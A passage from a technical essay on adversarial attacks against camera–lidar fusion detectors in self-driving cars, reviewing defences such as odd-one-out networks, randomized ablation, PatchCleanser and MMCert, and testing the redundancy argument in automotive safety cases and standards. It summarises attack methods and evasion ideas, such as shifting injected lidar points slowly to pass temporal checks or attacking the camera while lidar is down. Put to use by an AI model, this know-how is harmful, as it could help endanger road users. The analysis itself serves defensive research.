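*You Can't See Me* prints this inequality reversed. At 32 km/h and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the car needs about 10 m to stop. If the pedestrian reappears 8 m ahead, even perfect detection from then on can't prevent a collision.

Cao and colleagues simulated this with Apollo, assuming an ideal attack that removes every point in its sector. Without an attack, the car stopped more than 10 m before the obstacle. Under attack, it kept accelerating towards 32 km/h and could hit the obstacle even if the obstacle was inside the erased sector for only 40% of the driving time. A car whose detector finds the pedestrian in 60% of frames could therefore still hit the pedestrian if the missed frames come just before the car needs to brake.

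Memory of earlier frames helps a detector most in the first moments of an attack, when some of those frames still show the pedestrian. An attacker can continue until every frame in memory is affected. ATLAS includes a version of CenterPoint that combines four frames. When the attack covered a 40° sector, this version missed about 47% of targets in the first attacked frame and about 90% once all four frames were under attack. Its miss rate fell to about 15% in the first clean frame afterwards. PTT, a detector with a 32-frame memory, still missed 79% of targets with a 40° sector.

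The nine detectors in ATLAS ranked in almost the opposite order for resistance to removal and resistance to injected false points (R² = 0.87). When the removal attack covered a 60° sector, PTT missed 50% of the erased vehicles and single-frame CenterPoint missed 77%. In the hardest injection test, PTT reported 50% of the phantom vehicles and CenterPoint reported 32%. LoGoNet was between them in both tests, at 68% and 37%. It is the only fusion detector in the set, so the reversal may not hold among fusion detectors.

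Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method, pasting the points of recorded objects into other scenes, teaches detectors to accept any cluster of points that looks like a car. To test whether the cause was instead a lack of memory, they added a memory module to the lidar-only detector PHiM. The module reduced the miss rate under a removal attack with a 60° sector from 87% to 82%, but PHiM then reported more phantom vehicles in five of the six injection tests.

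## Defences built on tolerance of missing input

If a system can tell that a camera image is false, it can discard the image and run on lidar alone. The false reading then becomes a missing one, which a detector can learn to handle. This is the strongest reason to expect tolerance of benign failure to help against attacks. CMT, for example, detects nothing without lidar after ordinary training, so discarding a false point cloud is useful only if CMT has had masked-modal training.

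Tolerance is necessary for this defence but not sufficient, because something has to decide what to discard. Let T be the share of cars that the detector finds without the camera. Let h be the share of cars for which an attacker can find an image that makes the system miss the car without causing it to discard the camera. The share R of cars that the system finds under any camera attack then satisfies

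R ≥ T − h

If T is 90% and h is 15%, the system finds at least 75% of cars. Failure tests measure T but give no information about h.

A system can make h irrelevant by never using the camera, which is the baseline a more selective defence has to beat. Without the camera, CMT would score 61.7 mAP whatever an attacker did to the images, but it would lose 8.6 points in normal driving and have no camera evidence to counter a lidar attack.

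### An odd-one-out network

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, trained a model to find the false input and exclude it. For object detection on KITTI, the model receives a colour image, a depth map from lidar and a second depth map computed from a pair of cameras. It extracts features from each input separately, then works in three steps:

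1. An odd-one-out network compares the three sets of features and outputs four probabilities, one for each input being false and one for all three being clean.
2. Four small fusion networks, called experts, combine the features. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses everything.
3. The model adds up the experts' outputs, weighting each by the matching probability.

If the odd-one-out network gives a probability of 0.95 that the image is false, the expert that never receives the image gets 95% of the weight.

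Yang and colleagues trained these parts on clean data and on attacks against one input at a time, which is a limited form of adversarial training. They left the feature extractors unchanged, so they trained only about 3% of the model's parameters.

Their test attacks could change each input value by up to 16 on a scale of 256, and they computed the attacks with full knowledge of the defence. The table shows average precision for cars of medium difficulty.

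| Model | Clean | Image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion by concatenation | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Kim and Ghosh's mixing layer, trained on attacks | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Learned weighting of inputs, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out network and experts | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Separate models trained without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

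Ordinary fusion failed even though two of its three inputs were intact. The odd-one-out model came within 3 to 5.4 points of the models in the last row, which show what perfect exclusion would achieve. Here the defence turned most of the available tolerance of missing input into robustness to attack, but lost 2.9 points on clean data.

The method works better when the inputs share more information. On KITTI, the odd-one-out network identified the attacked input in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases. Yang and colleagues also tested it on kitchen videos, using images, motion and sound as inputs. These share less information, and the network recognised clean data as clean only 66.8% of the time.

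Protecting a real vehicle is also harder than achieving the KITTI result. The model drew 2D boxes, and all the attacks were digital. Two of the three inputs came from cameras, so a printed patch could alter both the colour image and the stereo depth map. The two false inputs might then agree, which would make the lidar appear to be the faulty input. Yang and colleagues list physical attacks and attacks on several inputs as future work.

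### When a camera and a lidar disagree

When only two sensors are used, a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong, a limit formalised in coding theory. Discarding the intact sensor by mistake is worse than discarding neither. In the earlier example, the attacked camera contributes −4 and the intact lidar +3, for a total of −1. Discarding the lidar lowers the total to −4, so the detector misses the car by a wider margin.

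A third sensor can settle a disagreement between camera and lidar if it can detect the object by itself. Radar is the obvious candidate, but in the blur tests by Zhou and colleagues it made up for almost none of the lost camera information, so it may not help much.

A defence can also check lidar readings against earlier frames. If the lidar places a car 7 m farther away than it did a tenth of a second ago, the car would have to be pulling away at 70 m/s, so the reading is probably false. An attacker can get around this check by moving the false points only 0.3 m per frame, which implies a believable 3 m/s and still moves them 7 m in 2.3 seconds.

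Other checks rely on physics. For example, a solid object blocks laser beams and leaves an empty region behind it, whereas injected points may not. Xiao and colleagues cite several defences of these kinds, including Shadow-Catcher, which examines these empty regions, ADoPT, which compares lidar points over time, and PhyScout, which checks consistency in both space and time.

Checks that compare sensors fail if the attacker makes the false readings agree. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) inserted a false object into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. In a test on 400 KITTI scenes, the attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases. Khan simulated the effects on the sensor data without building the attack hardware, so the test doesn't show how hard it would be to synchronise two real attacks.

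Some tolerant detectors already have a component that could decide what to discard, such as the router in Zhao and colleagues' SARFusion. ReliFusion, the detector in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, computes a confidence score for each sensor and weights the sensors accordingly. But both designs address malfunction and difficult conditions. A sharp, well-lit image with an adversarial patch has none of the usual signs of malfunction, and a white-box attacker can optimise the patch to both hide the car and raise the camera's confidence score.

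### The cost of discarding a healthy sensor

Yang and colleagues' odd-one-out network wrongly flagged an input in 3.8% of clean KITTI cases. At ten frames a second, a check with that error rate would discard a healthy sensor about every 2.6 seconds if its errors were independent.

Discarding the lidar lowers CMT's mAP by 32 points. Even if every false alarm removed the lidar, the average loss over all frames would be only about 1.2 points. That average is misleading if false alarms cluster at night or in spray, where readings from healthy sensors often conflict and the detector may need both sensors.

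An attacker can also trigger the check on purpose. Crude interference that makes the lidar data look false would force CMT to rely on its cameras and lose the same 32 points. Excluding inputs therefore can't make a detector more robust than its tolerance of missing input allows, and a sensitive check makes it easier for an attacker to reduce performance to that level.

### How masked copies can outvote an attacker

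A second kind of defence makes many copies of the input, hides a different part of each, and runs the model on all of them, without trying to identify the false input. If the attacker controls only a small part of the input, many copies contain nothing false.

Suppose a model classifies 100 masked copies of an image as "car" or "no car", and 80 of them give the right answer, "car". The attacker can alter a small region that is visible in at most 20 of the copies. In the worst case, all 20 had voted "car" and now vote "no car":

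- votes for "car": at least 80 − 20 = 60
- votes for "no car": at most 20 + 20 = 40

"Car" still wins, whatever the attacker puts in the region. The other 80 copies are identical to those from the clean image, so their votes can't change. The guarantee holds for up to 29 altered copies, when "car" wins by 51 votes to 49 at worst, but 30 would allow a tie.

Under this rule, greater tolerance directly gives a model a larger proven margin. If the model had classified only 65 masked copies correctly, 20 altered copies could turn a 65–35 majority for the correct answer into a 45–55 minority.

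Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, applied this idea to random pixels. Each copy keeps k of the image's d pixels. If an attacker changes ρ pixels anywhere in the image, the probability that a copy contains at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The right answer is safe if its share of the votes exceeds one half by more than Δ. On small images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of 784 pixels. Three changed pixels then appear in about 16% of copies and eight in about 38%, so protection against eight requires about 88% of copies to vote correctly.

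Random masks add uncertainty because the votes are only a sample. If 80 of 100 votes are correct, the true share is at least 72%, with 95% confidence. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies per prediction to narrow that margin.

On the digits, their classifier was 96.7% accurate and was proven to withstand any change to eight pixels on at least half of the test images. On ImageNet, they kept 1,000 of 50,176 pixels. The guarantee covered 16 changed pixels on at least half of the images, but accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 76.15% for an undefended model.

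They also found that the guarantees were stronger when the model could tell which pixels were missing. They encoded each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0), which no real colour produces. A rival method that replaced missing pixels with random values had a typical guarantee of four pixels rather than eight on the digits, and one rather than 16 on ImageNet.

### Masks that cover a whole patch

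A guarantee against 16 pixels is of little use against a printed patch, which may cover hundreds. A patch is one connected region, however, so a single block-shaped mask can cover it. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, used this fact to build a defence for any image classifier. They chose a grid of overlapping masks such that at least one mask completely covers any patch up to a stated size. The procedure is:

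1. Classify the image under each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each copy whose answer is in the minority and add every mask to it as a second mask. If all of these two-mask copies give the same answer as the one-mask copy, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

Xiang and colleagues proved that no patch within the size limit can change the result if the model correctly classifies the clean image under every pair of masks. One of the masks covers the patch, so the model classifies at least one copy in step 1 correctly, and the copies can't all agree on a wrong answer. A wrong minority answer fails in step 2 because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. If the correct answer is in the minority, the copy whose mask covers the patch passes, because the patch is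 hidden and the model classifies that copy correctly under every second mask.

Unlike a majority vote, this procedure can return the correct answer even when the model gives it for only one first-round copy. But an image is certified only if the model answers correctly under every pair of masks.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, showed how much a defence can depend on the classifier's tolerance of missing input. They tested the same defence, PatchCleanser with 36 masks, on German traffic signs, first with an ordinary ResNet-50 and then with one trained on images partly covered by pairs of those masks.

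| Method | Images | Attack covered | Accuracy on clean images, with defence | Certified accuracy | Copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation | ImageNet | Any 16 pixels | 61.0% | At least 50% | 10,000 |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | Square patch, 2% of the image | 83.9% | 62.1% | Up to about the square of the number of masks |
| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | Traffic signs | Square patch, 2.4% of the image | 96.1% | 4.8% | Up to 666 |
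| PatchCleanser, training with masks | Traffic signs | Square patch, 2.4% of the image | 93.7% | 60.0% | Up to 666 |

With ordinary training, the defence lowered accuracy under an actual patch attack from 76.6% to 74.6%. Training with masks raised the defended accuracy to 85.7%.

A smaller network with ordinary training had an error rate of about 3% when a mask was at the border of the sign, but 50% to 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. Those four masks cover the digits, and a 30 sign without its digits looks like an 80 sign. The defence could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. Averaging tolerance over all the masks would have hidden the cause.

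A certified accuracy of 60% means that 60% of labelled test images had a proof. A vehicle cannot check whether its image of the sign in front of it has such a proof, because the check requires the correct label and a clean image.

Computing time is another obstacle. Running 666 copies of every frame at ten frames a second would take 6,660 passes a second, though the system needs only 36 copies of a frame when all the first-round answers agree. *MRCert* (2026) describes a simpler variant that raises a warning when any one-mask answer differs from the answer for the unmasked image. But Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep triggering these warnings, which a driverless car can't pass to a human.

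*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels, and *CertVLA* (2026) extends it to models that control robots from camera images and instructions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) also lists two certified defences, DetectorGuard and the mask-based ObjectSeeker, against patches that hide objects from image detectors.

### Certificates for several sensors

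Double masking can be applied to whole sensors if each mask removes one sensor. Certifying the result against an attack on any one sensor then requires the detector to be correct after losing any two. A detector with only a camera and a lidar can't meet this condition because it would have no input left. With three sensors, the detector must be able to find the object from any one of them alone. Shoukry and Tabuada's condition for control systems leads to the same requirement.

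Certificates for two sensors must therefore assume a limit on how much data the attacker can change. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extends randomized ablation to several inputs by sampling each one separately. In one test, a model marked the drivable road in KITTI scenes from a colour image and a depth map of 465,750 pixels each. Each of the 100 ablated copies of a scene kept a random sample of 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels.

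The number of pixels kept from each sensor determines how well the method protects that sensor. A changed colour pixel appears in about 1.9% of copies and a changed depth pixel in about 0.2%. An attacker can therefore reach 20% of the copies by changing about 12 colour pixels or about 100 depth pixels. A designer can better protect the sensor that is easier to attack by keeping fewer of its pixels, as long as the model stays accurate with so little data.

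The method doesn't protect against patches of realistic size. A patch covering 1% of the colour image has about 4,660 pixels, and practically every copy would contain some of them.

MMCert's guarantees are stronger for missing data than for false data. On a task that recognises emotions from video and sound, certified accuracy was above 60% when an attacker could delete ten frames from each input, but 0% when the attacker could change them. The vote count explains part of the difference. Deleting data can remove votes for the right answer but can't create false copies that vote for another answer. If the right answer leads by 80 votes to 20, an attacker has to remove 60 of its votes to force a tie but switch only 30, which is the same factor of two that separates erasures from errors in coding theory.

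MMCert also needed a model that tolerates missing input. The original models had low accuracy on the sampled inputs, so MMCert retrained them on inputs with at least 95% of the data removed. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of sampled copies.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) appears to contain the only published certificate for camera–lidar 3D detection. It uses random noise instead of masks, and covers a car ahead that turns or changes its distance within a stated range. Both sensors still record the scene correctly in these cases, so the certificate does not apply to a false reading from one of them.

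Huang and colleagues tested 62 simulated scenes in which the car could turn by up to 30° either way. They certified a box overlap above 50% in 53% of scenes for the fusion detector CLOCs, and in none for a camera-only or a lidar-only detector. Another fusion detector, FocalsConv, had a certified detection in every scene, but never a certified overlap above 50%. All four detectors scored 100% on the undisturbed scenes. Calculating the rotation certificate took 600,000 noisy samples, but this is done before deployment.

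Nobody appears to have published a masking certificate for camera–lidar detection, but one seems feasible if the attacker has only a small patch. The system could mask parts of the images and leave the lidar data intact, so a detector that tolerates camera loss might pass many of the two-mask tests. The defence would be worthwhile only if it certified more objects than the detector finds with lidar alone, since ignoring the cameras already protects those objects from every camera attack.

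### What to measure before counting tolerance as evidence

For a system that detects and excludes false inputs, an engineer needs T for the objects that matter, at the score threshold the vehicle uses. The mAP from a missing-camera test isn't enough. The engineer also needs to know how often the system excludes a healthy sensor, measured separately for night, rain and other conditions in which the sensors tend to disagree.

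The hardest quantity to measure is h. The test attacks have to target the check and the detector together, because the check may easily spot an attack computed against the detector alone. Even then, failing to find an attack that works doesn't prove that h is small. The test should also include attacks that try to make the system discard the wrong sensor.

For a masking defence, the relevant tolerance is accuracy under the masks it uses. PatchCleanser's proof requires a correct prediction for every pair of masks on the same image, so average accuracy over masks or images isn't enough. The engineer must also show that a realistic attack stays within the patch size the proof covers, for example by measuring how much of the image a printed patch fills at the closest relevant distance. The system must also process all the masked copies of the image within the time available for one frame.

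Both kinds of defence need separate tests for hidden and invented objects. A system that keeps any box found in at least one masked copy makes cars hard to hide, but it lets an attacker create a phantom car by fooling a single copy.

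## The redundancy argument for safety, premise by premise

Developers of self-driving cars set out their reasons for trusting a vehicle in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Tolerance of sensor failure usually enters it through the redundancy argument. Written out in full, that argument has four premises:

1. Each sensor alone is enough to detect the hazard.
2. When one sensor fails, the detector falls back on the healthy one.
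3. A failed sensor goes silent or is recognisably faulty.
4. The sensors fail independently, so the probability that both fail is the product of their separate probabilities.

If all four hold, losing one sensor is safe and losing both is too rare to matter.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published some of the clearest statements of this reasoning, though not to defend fusion detectors. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that sensors feeding one shared model of the surroundings complement each other but are not redundant. Mobileye instead uses two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar, and each builds its own complete model.

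### Is one sensor enough?

In failure tests, lidar alone is nearly enough, but cameras alone are not. MEFormer, one of the most tolerant fusion detectors, keeps 89% of its mAP without cameras but only 59% without lidar. But these figures are averages over all objects, and a safety case has to cover particular hazards.

Lidar alone may be enough for a slow shuttle in a town but not for a car on a motorway, which has to detect obstacles from farther away. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 24 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 96 m from 100 km/h, not counting reaction time. The nuScenes lidar records at most about 100 points on an object 80 m away.

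Mobileye tests the premise on whole vehicles. Its *True Redundancy* describes one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. This is a more demanding test than an mAP score, but the premise still can't hold for everything a driver needs to know. For example, radar and lidar don't record the colour of a traffic light.

An attacker can look for cases in which the remaining sensor is weakest, such as a distant pedestrian with few lidar points, and attack the camera there. The best reply is to limit the claim to the hazards, distances and conditions in which tests show that each sensor is enough on its own. This works, and it fits the direction of regulation. Draft UN rules would require manufacturers to describe the roads, weather and lighting in which a system is meant to operate, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global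 Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### Does the detector fall back on the healthy sensor?

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, argues that a vehicle with independent systems can keep driving safely when one fails, whereas a vehicle with low-level fusion has to stop immediately. The seven detectors that scored almost nothing without lidar in the tests by Zhang, Wang and Zuo support his argument, but none of them had been trained for missing sensors. A fusion detector with masked-modal training falls back on its cameras, though it loses a third or more of its mAP, which may still be a good reason to stop.

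The fallback works in these tests because the detector receives a blank input. An attacker can leave the camera running and show it a misleading scene. A patch sharply lowered a car's score this way on TransFusion, a detector that loses little accuracy without its cameras.

A developer could reply that the vehicle will detect and discard the false image, but this reply is much weaker when the vehicle has only one camera view and one lidar view of the hazard, because a disagreement between them doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Yang and colleagues' odd-one-out network did this well with three inputs, against digital attacks on one input at a time. The fallback premise can therefore be true when a sensor fails but false when the same detector is attacked.

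### Does a failed sensor look faulty?

Even ordinary failures can be hard to recognise from the sensor data. A black image is obvious, but a stuck camera delivers a sharp picture of an earlier moment, and a wet black car that reflects no laser light looks like empty road in lidar data. Both failures lowered accuracy in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, so the premise needs support from separate checks in the vehicle.

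Such checks can be as simple as a timestamp, which exposes a repeated frame, or a checksum, which exposes data that changed between the sensor and the computer. No health check detects an adversarial patch, because every component is working correctly. The patch is a real object, and the camera records it correctly and sends an authentic image on time.

The best reply is to check the data's content as well. That works against some attacks, such as the laser removal attack that Cao and colleagues' checks detected, but an attacker who knows the check can try to pass it.

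### Are the failures independent?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the most exact version of the independence premise. Its target is fewer than one dangerous perception error per billion hours of driving. Testing a system directly against that target would take more than a billion hours, or about a year of driving by 3.3 million cars.

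Their solution is to build three subsystems with different technologies and take a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous. They call a missed danger a miss and a false one a ghost. The subsystems don't have to be fully independent. For any two of them, with errors r₁ and r₂ of the same type, it is enough that

P(r₁ and r₂) ≤ c · P(r₁) · P(r₂)

If c is 1, the errors coincide no more often than they would by chance. A larger c allows them to coincide more often.

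The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, and if each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each pair does so with probability at most cp². The vote therefore misses with probability at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most

6cp²

With c = 1, a target of one in a billion requires each subsystem to make each type of error no more than about once in 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that engineers who test each subsystem separately need about 100,000 examples instead of a billion. Mobileye similarly expects its two channels to need tens of thousands of hours of validation data.

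The saving depends on c, and bad weather can raise c considerably. As an invented example, suppose dense fog covers 1% of driving hours, and a camera and a lidar each fail in 0.5% of foggy hours and 0.005% of clear ones. Each sensor then fails in about 1 of 10,000 hours overall. If the failures are independent within each type of weather, both sensors fail in the same hour about once in 4 million hours. Multiplying the overall rates would give once in 100 million. The shared weather alone therefore makes c about 25, and the three-subsystem design would then need each subsystem to err no more than once in about 390,000 hours.

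Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidars, but expect the errors to differ. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report a ghost because particles in the air reflect its beam. Since they count misses and ghosts separately, they think the sensors' errors are still likely to be approximately independent.

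This answers only part of the objection. Fog also weakens the echo from a distant car, so a lidar can miss the car as well as report ghosts. Wei and colleagues rate both sensors as poor in fog. Separate tests of each subsystem can't show how often both sensors miss the same object, so that has to be measured directly.

Testing the subsystems together for the same length of time can't settle the question either. Suppose two subsystems each miss a danger once in 77,000 hours. Even if they always missed together, a 100,000-hour test would have more than a one in four chance of recording no joint miss. An engineer would need billions of hours to confirm by counting that joint misses are as rare as independence implies, and the independence assumption was meant to make such long tests unnecessary. Engineers therefore have to justify a small c mainly by analyzing how the subsystems could fail together.

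### Shared causes in ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, engineers can't simply assume that elements fail independently. Part 9 of the standard covers the analysis of dependent failures (ISO, 2018). Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* distinguishes common cause failures, in which one event or root cause makes two or more elements fail, from cascading failures, in which the failure of one element makes others fail.

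The standard also limits how far redundancy can relax other requirements. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may split one requirement between two redundant elements and give each a lower level. For example, two elements at level B can together meet a level D requirement. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that the elements must be sufficiently independent. If they aren't, both keep the original level.

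A camera and a lidar that feed one fusion network always share the layers that merge their features, and they may also share a power supply, a clock, a mounting and a computer. When losing lidar leaves an ordinarily trained detector unable to use intact camera images, the effect resembles a cascading failure. An engineer would have difficulty arguing that the two paths through such a network are independent elements.

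Attacks fit less easily into this analysis because Part 9 of ISO 26262 doesn't address nominal performance, meaning how well a system performs when nothing in it is broken. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly distinguish functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether a working system makes safe decisions. A detector that misses a car because of a patch may be running exactly as its developers built it. The 2019 paper on decomposition proposes extending dependent failure analysis to such performance limits, so that the analysis would at least include shared weaknesses of perception.

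An attacker can weaken the independence premise in two ways. The first is to deceive both sensors with one object, as Cao and colleagues did with a printed cone on a miniature road, which makes the attacker a common cause of both failures. The second is to wait until one sensor has failed and then attack the other. If a vehicle's lidar is down for 1 in 10,000 hours, an attack on the camera at a random time has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coinciding with the fault, but an attacker who can tell when the lidar is down can attack during that hour.

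When an attack on one sensor is enough to hide the hazard, independence no longer matters, because the second sensor doesn't have to fail.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a vehicle has two channels, each of which fails recognisably in 1 of 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent and the detector can run on either channel, it loses both in

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million hours

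Now suppose the vehicle meets an attack once in a million hours. The attack deceives one channel, and half the time this is enough to hide a hazard from the detector. The detector then misses a hazard because of an attack in

1/1,000,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 2 million hours

A successful attack is 50 times as likely as a double failure, even though a given channel fails 100 times as often as the vehicle is attacked. These figures are invented, and the ratio depends on them. With the fog from the earlier example, double failures would occur about once every 4 million hours, and a successful attack would be only twice as likely as a double failure.

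In general, the rate of missed hazards is roughly

c · p₁ · p₂ + a · s

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the channels, a is the rate of attacks and s is the share that succeed. More reliable sensors reduce only the first term. If both channels in the example failed ten times less often, double failures would become 100 times rarer, but the total would fall by only about 2%.

### Are attacks too rare to matter?

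The most common reply is that attacks on sensors are rare and hard to stage, and the experiments partly support this. Cheng and colleagues' road patch required full knowledge of the detector and worked only within about 9 m, and Cao and colleagues' laser had to be within 10 m of the lidar. Someone who wants to cause a crash has simpler methods, such as putting an obstacle on the road.

In the example, however, double failures become the larger risk only if attacks are rarer than one in 50 million hours. China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If each drove 12 hours a day, another invented figure, the fleet would take about 17 months to drive 50 million hours. One attack on any vehicle in that time would reach the break-even rate.

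Showing that attacks are this rare would also take years. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 50 million hours, a company would need about 150 million hours without an attack, or more than four years of driving by the whole fleet. It would have to be sure it would have noticed any attack in that time. There appears to be no published measurement of how often attackers target the sensors of vehicles on the road.

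The past rate of attacks is a poor guide to the future rate, because attacks can become more frequent once someone publishes a method or a printable pattern. Publication has no such effect on benign faults like dirty lenses. A single patch beside a junction can also affect every passing vehicle that uses the same detector, whereas wear in a camera affects only the vehicle carrying it.

Security engineers usually estimate how difficult an attack is instead of how often it will happen. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, they rate how feasible each attack path is, based for example on the time, expertise and equipment it takes, and combine this rating with the harm the attack could cause. A feasibility rating can justify spending less effort on an attack that needs a laser aimed at a moving car, but engineers can't add it to a sensor's failure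 rate.

### Do results on research models apply to real vehicles?

A company might also reply, largely correctly, that published attacks target research models, not the detectors in its vehicles. BEVFusion, TransFusion and the other detectors in these studies are public models trained on public datasets, and companies rarely publish their own. A commercial detector may have better training data, more sensors and additional checks.

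But if attack results on research models don't transfer to a commercial detector, there is no reason to assume that sensor-failure results on the same models do. A company that cites masked-modal training as evidence of tolerance can't dismiss attack results only because they come from the same kind of model.

Keeping a detector secret makes some attacks harder, since most of the strongest results rely on full knowledge of the network. But the frustum attack of Hallyburton and colleagues did not need that knowledge. Cao and colleagues attacked two complete driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, though both are open source. Secrecy is a good reason not to copy published success rates into a safety case, but it doesn't show that the real rate is low. A company has full access to its own detector, so it can run the attacks and measure the rate.

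### Do separate pipelines solve the problem?

The strongest of the four replies is that results on feature-level fusion don't apply to separate pipelines. False camera data can't alter a separate lidar detector's output, so the effect on safety depends on the rule for merging the two detectors' outputs.

The table uses invented figures. Each channel independently misses a hazard in 1 of 10,000 hours and reports a false one equally often, with no sign that it has failed. Attacks occur once in a million hours and deceive one channel half the time. The attacker tries to hide a hazard or fake one, and doesn't know when the other channels are failing.

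| The vehicle brakes if | Hazard missed by accident | Hazard hidden by attack | False alarm by accident | False alarm by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either channel reports a hazard | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Both channels report it | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| Two of three channels report it | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 10 billion |

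If either channel can trigger braking, an attack on one channel almost never hides a hazard, but there is a false alarm every 5,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there can be dangerous at high speed with another car behind. Requiring both channels to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but makes hazards easy to miss. Autoware uses a rule of this kind, and in Cao and colleagues' laser tests it detected none of the targets that had lost all their lidar points.

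The majority vote of three performs well in every column. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed it for accidental errors, but its redundancy also protects against an attack on one channel, because the attack succeeds only when one of the other two channels also errs.

Mobileye's later design has two channels instead of three. Shashua compares it to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking, "What is the probability that they both crash simultaneously?" The comparison suits accidental crashes but doesn't address what the vehicle does when both channels are running and only one reports a pedestrian. Mobileye's two descriptions of the design don't include a rule for that case.

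Separate pipelines also don't help against an attack that deceives two channels at once. If such attacks were as common and as successful as the invented attacks, every rule in the table would allow a hidden hazard once in 2 million hours. The altered cone defeated Apollo and Autoware this way, although both systems merge decisions. The reply therefore holds against single-modality attacks, provided the merging rule counters the attacker's goal and the pipelines share nothing an attacker can reach.

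### Can planning absorb a missed detection?

A vehicle's software tracks objects over time rather than acting on single frames, and its planner chooses a speed that leaves room for error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a system that misses a slower vehicle 100 m ahead once and detects it 100 milliseconds later, a delay the passengers wouldn't notice.

Planning can absorb random misses because they rarely last, but an attack can hide an object for seconds. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, the car hit the altered cone every time, even with Apollo's tracking and planning running.

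Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also expect planning to help in fog. If the lidar receives reflections from the air, the system would classify high speed as dangerous and slow the vehicle, making an emergency stop less risky. This is a sensible response to visible degradation, but an adversarial patch on a clear day gives the planner no reason to slow down.

A planner that always keeps the vehicle slow enough to stop for an object detected late would also protect against attacks. Choosing that speed requires knowing how late detection might be, which depends on how long an attacker can keep the object hidden. The reply is sound for brief misses, but a developer can extend it to attacks only by testing the whole vehicle against attacks that last for seconds.

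### How the standards treat attacks and machine learning

Car makers handle machine learning and attacks largely under separate standards. For machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components. It includes guidance on assurance arguments, the kinds of evidence they need and the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative reasoning.

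None of those three causes is itself an attack, though a detector that misses a car because of an adversarial patch has produced an insufficient output. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* reports that the document also stresses cybersecurity measures to protect algorithms and communications. Protecting the algorithm from tampering wouldn't stop an adversarial patch, because the patch doesn't change the software.

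UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products, centers on a safety case that must cover machine learning, among other subjects. It requires a security plan but leaves most security engineering to other standards. ISO/SAE 21434 provides a process for that work but doesn't prescribe specific technical solutions, so engineers have to add adversarial inputs to their list of threats themselves.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes vehicle cybersecurity a legal requirement in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment covering the vehicle's individual elements, their interactions and the vehicle's links to external systems. Authorities must refuse approval if the assessment is missing or the manufacturer hasn't tested its security measures sufficiently. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring vehicles for attacks after their first registration.

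It is less clear whether the regulation covers a printed patch. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", which clearly includes malicious software that alters camera data. A patch on another car's bumper doesn't tamper with any component, but the regulation defines a threat broadly, as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm. A cautious manufacturer would include patches in its risk assessment, but another might leave them out and argue that they are a matter of perception performance. A team working only on functional safety might, in turn, leave them to the security team.

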